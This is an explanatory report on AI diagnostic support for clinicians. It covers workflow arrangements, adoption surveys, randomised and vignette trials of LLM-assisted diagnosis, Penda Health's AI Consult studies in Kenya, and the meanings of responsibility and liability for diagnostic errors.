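# AI diagnostic support for physicians: clinician time, deference to the machine, and responsibility for errors

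## What is AI diagnostic support, and what does the physician in the loop do?

AI diagnostic support is software that interprets a patient's data and suggests or criticises diagnoses, tests or treatment for a clinician, who then decides. "Clinician" covers anyone who diagnoses and treats patients, including physicians, nurse practitioners and clinical officers. Earlier software mostly did one narrow job, such as marking suspicious areas on a mammogram. Most recent products run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text that answers in ordinary language, so a physician can ask it about almost any case. Engineers and lawyers use the term "human in the loop" when a person must review or approve the output before it affects the patient. Products differ greatly in what that person sees and how much time they have to review it.

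### How a primary-care visit reaches a diagnosis

A hypothetical 58-year-old man tells his general practitioner (GP) that he has felt tired for two months and has lost six kilograms without trying. She asks about his appetite, bowels, cough, mood, alcohol use and family history of illness. She then examines him and forms a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain his complaint. Test results move conditions up or down the list. In such cases, she often also asks the patient to come back in a few weeks to see how the symptoms have changed.

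Unexpected weight loss has many possible causes. Those listed in *Prioritising primary care patients with unexpected weight loss for cancer investigation* include cancers of the pancreas, lung, bowel and kidney, heart failure, chronic lung disease, malabsorption and hormonal disorders. Up to a quarter of patients never get an explanation, even after long follow-up. Men with unexpected weight loss are three times as likely as other men to receive a cancer diagnosis within three months, but the baseline risk is small, so most of them do not have cancer.

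Sorting this out is hard in general practice. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with 17 German GP trainees, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) point to symptoms that do not yet form a recognisable pattern, the rarity of any given serious disease among people at a first visit, and the few tests available. According to *Understanding missed opportunities for more timely diagnosis of cancer in symptomatic patients*, appointments also typically last as little as ten minutes, and custom in Britain and Denmark encourages patients to bring one problem at a time, so the man might come about his tiredness and never mention his weight.

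The best estimate of how often diagnosis goes wrong in English general practice comes from *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021). Pairs of trained GPs reviewed the records of 2,057 consultations from 2013–14 at 21 practices, looking for missed opportunities, where the evidence available at the time would have allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis. They agreed on 89, or 4.3% of consultations, and judged that 37% of those led to moderate or severe avoidable harm. With about 340 million consultations a year in England, even a rate that low affects millions of people. The estimate is uncertain, because the reviewers in each pair, working separately, agreed on only 35 of the 207 consultations that either had flagged, and the 89 include cases they rated only "possible".

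Where the process broke down matters more for AI than the overall rate does. Problems in the encounter (history, examination, choice of tests) played a part in 68% of the missed opportunities, and problems in following up and tracking information played a part in 48%. A tool that only helps a physician think during the visit will not find a test result that nobody followed up. The invented patient has such a result from eight months ago, when a blood test ordered by a colleague showed mild anaemia. In a man of his age who is losing weight, anaemia can mean slow bleeding from a bowel cancer.

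### What the software takes in and gives back

In the simplest form of AI diagnostic support, the physician types in a description of the case and the tool replies in prose. The reply lists possible conditions, reasons for and against each, further tests to consider and, in many products, references to the literature. For *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, Super, Bawa and Asan (2026) interviewed 15 American and Dutch primary-care physicians in the first half of 2025. One described entering symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, without the patient's name or date of birth, and asking for an interpretation in case she had missed something.

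The model works only from the information someone gives it. A Dutch GP in the same study had learned "the hard way" that a fuller description brings a better answer, and Dutch physicians had to ask explicitly for Dutch standards because the answers otherwise leaned on American ones. The same question can also produce different answers on different occasions. Some answers contain hallucinations, which are false statements or invented references written as fluently as the true ones, and most of the trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed had encountered them. One trainee observed that spotting a wrong answer takes some prior knowledge. This is a problem because physicians consult the tool when their own knowledge runs out.

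Products on the market in 2026 included OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service; UpToDate, an older reference work that now has a chatbot; and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to the Miami Herald. AI scribes, which listen to a visit and write the note, are not diagnostic support under the definition above, but the scribe maker Abridge is adding decision support to its product.

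Researchers usually test these systems on vignettes, which are written patient cases with a known diagnosis. A common score is top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first three listed. Suppose the man has bowel cancer and the software lists an overactive thyroid, diabetes and bowel cancer, in that order. That counts as a full success on top-3 accuracy, but a busy physician might not arrange a colonoscopy for a diagnosis listed third. Vignettes also leave out part of the diagnostic task, because the writer has already decided that the man's old anaemia is relevant enough to include.

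### One patient, four arrangements

The table lists four ways to place a physician between the software and the patient. The last row describes a system without such a physician.

| Arrangement | Who sees the patient | Who sees the AI output, and when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion from a chatbot | The physician | The physician, on asking, during or after the visit | The physician |
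| Background check of the record | The physician | The physician, if an alert appears during the visit | The physician |
| AI interview before the visit | The AI, by text or voice; then the physician | The physician, before meeting the patient | The physician, after her own examination |
| Whole case prepared for sign-off | The AI; possibly no physician | The physician, some time after the interview | The physician, mainly from the AI's write-up |
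| No case-by-case review | The AI | The patient, at once | The software, within limits its operator set |

**Second opinion.** The physician has examined the man and suspects depression. She types a summary into a chatbot, finds bowel cancer on the list that comes back, and orders a blood count. If she never opened the old blood result, the chatbot does not have it either. The advantage of this approach is that she forms her own view first, as most of the German trainees said they did. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one told Dreher and colleagues, although three of the 17 admitted to cases in which an output had come close to swaying them strongly. The weakness is that she has to think of asking, and a physician who feels sure of depression has no reason to. A Dutch GP told Super and colleagues about a case in which he knew he was stuck, that of a very ill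 woman of 60. The model proposed a rare systemic disease, and his guidebook supported that diagnosis.

**Background check.** The software reads the record while the physician writes in it, and alerts her when, for example, she records weight loss in a patient who had anaemia eight months ago. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya use a tool of this type, AI Consult, which they built with OpenAI. Such a tool can catch a problem even when the physician has no doubts. But she sees only what crosses the alert threshold that the clinic or the maker chose, and if the software misses something, she may take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

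**Interview before the visit.** The evening before, the man answers a chatbot's questions on his phone. With no ten-minute limit, he mentions both the weight loss and his father's bowel cancer. The physician reads a summary and a differential before he walks in. A clinic study has tested this arrangement with Google's conversational system AMIE. She still examines him and can ask everything again, but she now reads the software's differential before she has made her own.

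In **sign-off**, the software interviews the man and drafts the note, the differential, the test orders and the message to him. A physician opens the file later, perhaps as one of many in a queue, and approves, edits or rejects it. Google tried this in simulated consultations with g-AMIE, a version of AMIE. The physician can check whether the plan follows from the write-up, but she can't see that the man looks pale unless she calls him in, and if the write-up omits the anaemia, nothing on her screen shows that it is missing.

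The last column lists "the physician" for all four arrangements, but they differ in how much evidence she has independently of the software. In the first, she can compare the output with the whole encounter, while in the last she may have little besides the output itself.

A system without case-by-case review removes even that. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), an account of a Stanford–Harvard review of the field, describes chatbots that already triage symptoms and answer medication questions with no professional oversight at the moment of decision. If one of them attributes the man's tiredness to stress, he stays at home. Its operator may have set limits beforehand and may audit a sample of conversations afterwards, but nobody checks the answer before he acts on it. The result is much the same when a physician signs off files without reading them, except that the files carry the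 physician's name.

### How many physicians use it, and for what

Most US physicians report using AI, but mostly for tasks other than diagnosis. More than half use it daily, according to a Doximity survey cited in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026). Doximity is a professional network that offers AI tools to physicians. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which had 1,692 respondents in January and February, 72% used at least one AI application. The survey's 81% figure for "awareness or use" also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI applications their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Over the same period, use for assistive diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%.

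British figures look similar. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, found that 52% of 1,004 GPs used generative AI in clinical practice in January 2026, compared with 25% in a survey the year before. Of the 522 users, 145 (about 14% of all respondents) used it for differential diagnosis. The respondents were volunteers on an online network for doctors, so GPs in general may use it less.

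Among GPs in that survey who used generative AI, 47% of locums, who fill in temporarily at practices, used it for differential diagnosis, compared with 21% of partners. The numbers are small (31 of 66 locums), but they fit what the German trainees reported. One said that in hospital you call the senior physician, but when you are alone in a practice you are more inclined to ask the AI. The tool is more useful to a doctor without a colleague to ask, but that colleague might also have caught a bad answer.

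Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises an October 2026 paper in *JAMA* that covers 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians sent 270 million queries in that period. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of the queries, or more than 37 million. Treatment and management accounted for a larger share, often in fields outside the clinician's own specialty. The diagnosis share resembles the survey figures only by coincidence, because it is a percentage of questions and theirs are percentages of physicians. People may also ask a general chatbot different questions.

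None of these sources breaks down use by arrangement, but the interviews suggest that the chatbot second opinion is the most common. The German trainees mostly used free applications on their own devices, and seven of their practices had no integrated AI. When a physician uses a chatbot this way, the practice probably has no record of what the physician asked or what the chatbot answered.

### Four senses of responsibility

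Suppose the write-up leaves out the man's old anaemia, and the physician signs off a plan for a thyroid test and a review in three months. Nine months later, the man is diagnosed with bowel cancer. People who ask who is responsible may mean four different things.

They may want to know who or what *caused* the error. Here the software, the physician who approved its plan and the colleague who never followed up on the blood test all contributed. Having several causes is normal even without AI. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues found two or more breakdowns behind 72% of missed opportunities.

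*Moral blame* requires more than a causal contribution. The person must have been able to do better, and must have known, or been in a position to know, that something was wrong. If the clinic gave the physician sixty files to clear in an hour, some or most of the blame belongs to whoever set that pace. Software can cause the delay, but it is unclear what blaming it would mean.

Someone also owes the man a *professional explanation* of what happened and why it seemed reasonable at the time. A physician can owe this even if she is blameless. The explanation is harder to give when she relied partly on AI output that she did not keep. An American physician told Super and colleagues that he would not record a chatbot's references for later, whereas he could always go back to a textbook.

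*Legal liability* is the legal consequence of a harm, usually an obligation to pay compensation, and it varies by jurisdiction. A physician's liability commonly depends on whether they met the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. The maker of an AI tool may face product liability, which is responsibility for harm caused by a defective product and in many legal systems requires no proof of carelessness. Someone can therefore be liable without having done anything blameworthy, and a careless physician generally owes nothing if the patient is unharmed.

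Uncertainty about liability concerns physicians. The same American interviewee imagined himself in court and thought "the textbook says to do this" might earn some sympathy, but "ChatGPT told me to do it" would not. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would raise their trust in AI, 31% put clear liability frameworks first, more than any other action.

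## Do physicians diagnose better with AI in test cases and simulated consultations?

In the best-known trial of an LLM as a diagnostic aid, physicians with the model did hardly better than those without it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 US physicians in the last weeks of 2023. Nearly half were still in training, and only one worked in family medicine. All of them could consult their usual resources, such as UpToDate or Google, and half could also use GPT-4 through the paid version of ChatGPT. Everyone had an hour for up to six vignettes.

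The vignettes describe real patients and come from an unpublished collection, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. For each vignette, the physician listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked all of these answers without knowing which group they came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −4 to 8. GPT-4 on its own scored 92% on the same cases.

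Goh and colleagues suspect that prompting explains much of the gap. Their own prompt, refined over several attempts, contained the full case. The physicians got no training or instructions on how, or how often, to use the chatbot, and five of the 25 with access had never used it before. Chat logs from a related trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, show that many physicians pasted in the whole vignette, while others asked narrower questions, such as what the guidelines recommend for a certain kind of heart attack. A model given only a narrow question lacks the case details it would need to identify a wrong diagnosis.

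Physicians may also have read the right answer and rejected it. Goh and colleagues did not measure that, but later researchers did. The marking scheme may also have favored GPT-4, because it gives points for every relevant finding listed for or against a diagnosis, and a chatbot writes fuller lists than a physician with ten minutes per case. The estimate of the model's lead is also imprecise, because it comes from only three runs through six cases. The confidence interval for its 16-point advantage over the control group runs from 2 to 30 points.

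### Spoken consultations with simulated patients

Most later trials found a benefit. In *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, for example, access to GPT-4o improved physicians' performance on standard vignettes in a trial with 249 participants in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. A Spanish trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), comes closest to a GP's working day because it replaced written cases with spoken consultations with a simulated patient.

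Thirteen family physicians from Madrid's public health service each held 20 spoken consultations over the web with GPT-4o, which played a patient from a script. It answered only what the physician asked and gave examination findings on request, but refused requests for laboratory tests and scans. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant from the company Medsys AI listened in and displayed a differential diagnosis that changed during the consultation, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. The assistant also used GPT-4o, as well as a smaller version of the model and a library of more than 1,000 clinical guidelines, but had no access to the patient's script. After each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses.

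Adjusted top-3 accuracy was 62.3% without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a difference of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the diagnosis that physicians put first, accuracy was 47.8% without the assistant and 57.0% with it, and the interval for that difference, −1.0 to 20.1, includes zero. So there is fair evidence that the assistant helped physicians include the right condition in their top three, and weaker evidence that it helped them rank it first. Cusacovich and colleagues defend the top-3 measure by arguing that a GP at the end of a visit still has to choose tests, and the list guides that choice. Their argument is stronger for a cheap blood test than for a colonoscopy.

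The comparison probably overstates how useful the assistant would be in practice. Physicians without it could not look anything up, whereas a working GP can check a reference work, ask a colleague or see the patient again in two weeks. Goh's control group had UpToDate and Google, which may account for some of the difference between the two trials' results.

The cases were also deliberately hard. Physicians did 44 points better with the assistant in the hardest quarter of consultations and 8 points worse with it in the easiest. That contrast is partly an artefact, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that the unassisted physicians in the same experiment tended to miss. Cases that those physicians missed through bad luck were therefore counted as hard, which exaggerates the gain from the assistant in that group. But easy cases are common in general practice, and the trial provides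 no evidence that the assistant helps with them.

Medsys AI supplied the licence for its product, and at least one author lists the company as an affiliation. The physicians also knew which tool was being tested. But the three graders did not know which answers came from assisted consultations, and the team has published its data and code, so anyone can check the analysis.

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. When physicians could see the wrong suggestion, their own first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time, after adjustment. The software also generated suggestions during the unassisted consultations without showing them to physicians, whose first diagnosis still matched the wrong suggestion 38.8% of the time. Many of the shared errors would therefore have happened anyway, because some cases mislead both physicians and software. The remaining 17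 points might be the effect of seeing the suggestion, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8. Researchers can measure this effect better by planting errors deliberately.

### Rare diseases and kidney medicine

Two randomised trials from June 2026 used cases that most GPs would refer to a specialist. They tested whether an LLM helps when the data are complex or the physician may never have seen the disease.

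Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, built RaDaR, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and trained it on about 154,000 real and synthetic cases. They enrolled 84 physicians in neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics, of whom 76 finished. Each diagnosed five real cases from a Beijing hospital, with the text cut off before the diagnosis or any decisive test. The physicians first worked from memory, and both the control group and the RaDaR group got about one case in eight right. The control group then searched the internet and got 28.0% right. The RaDaR group used both the internet and RaDaR and got 49.4% right, 21 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 11 to 32).

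This is a fairer comparison than the Spanish one, since the control physicians had the resource most people would use. But they weren't allowed to use any LLM, so the result doesn't show whether RaDaR is better than an ordinary chatbot. Physicians in the RaDaR group were also more confident in their wrong diagnoses, rating their confidence as high or very high 65.9% of the time, compared with 27.1% in the control group. Physicians who are confident in a wrong diagnosis are less likely to refer the patient.

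*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) recruited 97 physicians in France, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, for a set of ten difficult vignettes that combined several kinds of data. Physicians in the AI group answered each case, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. They included the correct diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, against 37.2% for physicians who worked alone and 77.1% for GPT-5 by itself.

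Within the AI group, accuracy rose from 25.4% on the first answer to 57.5% on the revised one. This increase overstates the benefit, because the group's initial accuracy was well below the control group's 37.2%. Perhaps physicians who knew a suggestion was coming put less work into their first answer.

| Trial | Model | What physicians without AI could use | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
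| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Their usual resources, including web search | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Assistant built on GPT-4o | Nothing | 62.3% | 74.6% | No clear difference from physicians |
| Chen and colleagues | RaDaR | Internet search without LLMs | 28.0% | 49.4% | Not tested in the trial |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | No competing resource | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

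The scores in different rows measure different things, so only scores within a row can be usefully compared. The French trial's row is the most informative because Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded what happened to each answer. In 178 instances, the physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The physician corrected the answer in 85 of these (47.8%) and did not adopt the correct diagnosis in the other 93. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

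*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found somewhat higher uptake of correct advice. The 46 physicians in the study were 70.8% accurate unaided and 82.6% accurate with an LLM. When they had been wrong and the LLM's advice was right, they took it 64.3% of the time, which left more than a third of those errors uncorrected.

Training might raise these figures. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Pakistani university LUMS, all 60 participants had training in AI before they began. Bentegeac and colleagues report that those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%, a much larger gain than Goh found. Because both groups were trained, the trial measures the effect of LLM access among trained physicians, not the effect of training, and comparison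 with Goh's untrained American physicians is confounded by other differences between the trials. How the physician and the model share the work may also matter. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested two collaborative workflows. Physicians scored 85% and 82% with them, compared with 75% for physicians with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone.

### Physicians and AI systems compared in Warsaw

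Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, gave physicians and AI systems the same primary-care cases separately and required every participant to gather the information first. No physician had AI help, so the study does not directly test diagnostic support, but it does show how large the difference in raw ability between physicians and AI had become by the summer of 2026.

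Eight physicians in Warsaw, five specialists and three in training, spent about six hours interviewing simulated patients in typed Polish, 30 cases each. Five AI systems interviewed the same simulated patients, across all 150 cases. One was Doctorina, a commercial product that consults with patients directly and runs on several OpenAI models. The other four were general models given a one-sentence instruction to pretend to be a doctor. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 57.0% of cases and Doctorina's in 82.0%. The general models fell in between, with Kimi K3 at 78.7%, Claude Opus 5 at 74.0%, GPT-5.6-sol at 70.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 66.7%.

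Much of the physicians' deficit came from ranking a reasonable alternative first. If first diagnoses that the case authors listed as reasonable alternatives also count as correct, the physicians' score rises to 85.0% and Doctorina's to 97.3%. The physicians' plans were also weaker, with reviewers rating their choice of tests poor or very poor in 20.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for Doctorina.

Doctorina's own team ran this study. The authors include the product's co-founder and its clinical lead, and the reviewers could see which answers came from the product. The team ran Doctorina four times but discarded two runs because, according to its development lead, they came from a different version of the software. It based the main analysis on the remaining run with fewer technical failures. It also chose its main outcome after the protocol had specified a different pair of outcomes.

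The physicians could not consult anything. These weaknesses are serious, but they affect the size of the result more than its direction. The second eligible run gave almost the same lead over the physicians. All four general models, which the company did not build, also beat the physicians, although different reviewers scored those models.

All five systems gave a wrong first diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases, and in seven of those eight, so did every physician who had the case. The reference answer may be doubtful in some of these cases. In the others, as in many of the Madrid cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, an AI second opinion would repeat the physician's mistake.

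### What a vignette leaves out

Goh's vignettes put the history, examination and laboratory results into one text. To avoid giving the answer away, the researchers replaced the term "livedo reticularis", which points to a few specific diseases, with a description of a lacy red and purple rash. But the physicians still didn't have to examine the patient and notice the rash themselves, which can be the hard part of a real visit.

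LLMs used to be clearly weak at choosing what to ask. Nkansah and colleagues cite 2024 work in which general models did worse than physicians on cases from real patient data, and worse still when they had to request the information step by step. In Warsaw, newer models asked their own questions and did better than physicians. The weakness has evidently shrunk, at least with cooperative patients.

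Simulated patients are very cooperative. The one in Warsaw had instructions to answer truthfully. The one in Madrid gave examination findings on request, so physicians did not have to judge for themselves whether a belly was tender. Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge that their patients could not reproduce pain, anxiety or poor memory. The 58-year-old man with weight loss might say he has been eating less because he wants that to be the reason, or forget that his father had bowel cancer. None of these trials tested how physicians and software handle a false answer or a forgotten fact. The Madrid assistant also had access only to the conversation, so it could not have looked up a blood result from eight months earlier.

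Condensing a case for the software also removes information, and results from Chen and colleagues suggest how much this can reduce accuracy. When RaDaR received the full notes of patients at one Beijing hospital, it listed the right disease among its first five suggestions for 66.9% of them. When it received only the standard symptom terms that another program had extracted from the notes, the figure fell to 35.1%. A physician who types three lines into a chatbot condenses the case in a similar way. She presumably chooses what to include better than the program did, but she will tend to leave out what she already thinks is irrelevant.

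One way to avoid this problem is to use real records. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 model the unedited records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital and asked two experienced physicians for a diagnosis from the same records. The version published in 2026 covers 76 patients. At triage, when the records contain the least information, the model found the correct or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 50.0% and 55.3%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). Those real-world data were still what nurses and physicians had thought to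 ask and write down, and neither the model nor the two physicians in the comparison could see the patients.

Test cases also differ from general practice in that nearly all of them have an answer, even when they use real records or simulated patients. The Warsaw team matched its mix of diseases to Polish health-service statistics, but left out visits that ended with only a symptom on file. Most real patients with unexpected weight loss don't have cancer, and some never get an explanation. Software that always proposes something serious will do well when every case has a disease to find, and the scores don't count the unnecessary colonoscopies it would cause. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of clinical LLMs in which the models beat humans in only a third of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.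 Many of those studies used models that are now old, but the effect of realism is a reason to discount vignette scores for new models too.

### What better models would change

Scores for a model working alone go out of date fastest. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, scored 97% on Goh's six vignettes, compared with 92% for GPT-4. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview's median score was 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4. Physicians who used GPT-4 on those five cases had scored 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone, so they would have much more to gain from a better model. The Madrid assistant, which used GPT-4o, would probably also make fewer wrong suggestions with a current model, so there would be fewer chances for anyone to be misled.

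A more accurate model would not have changed Goh's central result unless the physicians had asked it better questions or believed more of its answers. GPT-4 alone already scored 92% on those cases, while the physicians using it scored 76%.

In the French data, physicians in the AI group started with 25.4% of cases right and corrected 47.8% of their errors when GPT-5 had the answer. If GPT-5 had been right every time and they had corrected their errors at the same rate, we can roughly estimate that they would have finished at about 61%, less than four points above their actual score. They would have gained far more by accepting every correct suggestion GPT-5 made.

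The rate could change. A newer model may give more convincing explanations, and physicians who see it succeed week after week may take its advice more readily. They would then presumably accept more of its wrong answers too. None of these trials tested physicians with both a weaker and a stronger model, so how uptake changes as models improve is still unknown.

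## Does AI support improve diagnosis and patient outcomes in working clinics?

Much of the evidence on AI diagnostic support with real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Penda and its electronic records supplier developed a tool called AI Consult, which runs on an OpenAI model. Penda's clinicians took part in two studies of the tool in 2025. Physicians who read the clinicians' notes found fewer errors when the clinicians had AI Consult, but patients did not clearly do better.

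### How AI Consult works

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, with more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, provide most of the care. Their cases range from infant fevers to high blood pressure. Clinicians in their position often have no senior colleague to consult.

Penda's first LLM tool, launched in February 2024, gave feedback only when the clinician pressed a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. The current version, from January 2025, runs in the background. The electronic record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. Each time the clinician finishes typing in one and moves on, the software sends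 everything written so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

A green tick means the model found nothing to flag. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell. A red alert opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her plan unchanged. Penda added the green tick after testing because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming.

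The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

The prompt sets the thresholds between colours with written instructions and examples of each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first, but this happened so often that Penda relaxed the rule. The requests for more history were medically reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too great a change in how the clinicians worked. A green tick therefore means that the model found no problem above the level Penda had chosen, and the history may still be incomplete.

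### Fewer errors on chart review

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software logged alerts that nobody saw. The study's headline count is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

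In the main study period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%), or one fewer for every 14 visits. These figures imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it.

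Installing the software was not enough to produce this result. During February, the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and both could be due to chance. Clinicians who could see the red alerts left nearly as many unresolved as those who could not. Penda then fixed a fault that had slowed the alerts, asked respected colleagues to coach the others, and showed each clinician with the tool how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group. The study therefore measures the combined effect of AI Consult and a management campaign to get clinicians to use it. A clinic that bought the software without such a campaign might see little change.

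OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and writing. Several authors work at OpenAI, and most of the others work at Penda. Random assignment and blinded rating limit how much those interests could have influenced the result. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but such disagreement usually makes a real difference between groups harder to detect rather than creating a false one.

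A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 in the other group. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, where a clinician can remove an "error" by writing down the answer to a question she had already asked.

Penda also called patients eight days after the visit. Of those whose clinician had AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits.

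Two deaths in Penda's safety reports suggest that the software might have a larger benefit in preventing deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after a visit in which the silent version of the software logged several red alerts without showing them to the clinician. An infant with fever and low oxygen died early in the rollout, when the clinician had the tool but red alerts did not appear reliably. The study team judged that both deaths might have been preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. Two cases cannot establish that the software prevents deaths, and deaths are so rare in primary care that even a large study records few.

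### The randomised trial

A second trial, which tracked patient outcomes, began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

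The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which of the reported problems counted as treatment failure. The definition covered a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

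Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours AI. Because treatment failure was rare, that odds ratio means a roughly 23% lower risk. The 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit, but it makes a halving of treatment failures unlikely.

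Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions. The likely cause is that the two groups of officers worked in different clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| North, where patients are sicker | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
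| South, where patients are healthier | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse in total because most of its patients come from the clinic with sicker people. The real trial had imbalances of this size. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the figures were 90 and 585. The trial assigned officers rather than patients, so a few busy officers could put most of a clinic's patients in one group. The adjusted analysis is the better guide because it allows for differences between clinics and between officers.

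The estimate favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it appears, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, so we would expect most to favour the same side.

### Why rare outcomes need very large trials

In a group with about 94 treatment failures, chance typically shifts the count by about 10 in either direction (the square root of 94), and shifts the difference between two such groups by about 14. If AI Consult prevented a fifth of treatment failures, a group of this size would have 19 fewer, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

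Agweyu and colleagues had planned for 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, so detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take around 40,000. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital, and the odds ratio could lie anywhere from 0.30 to 1.94. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in these serious events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

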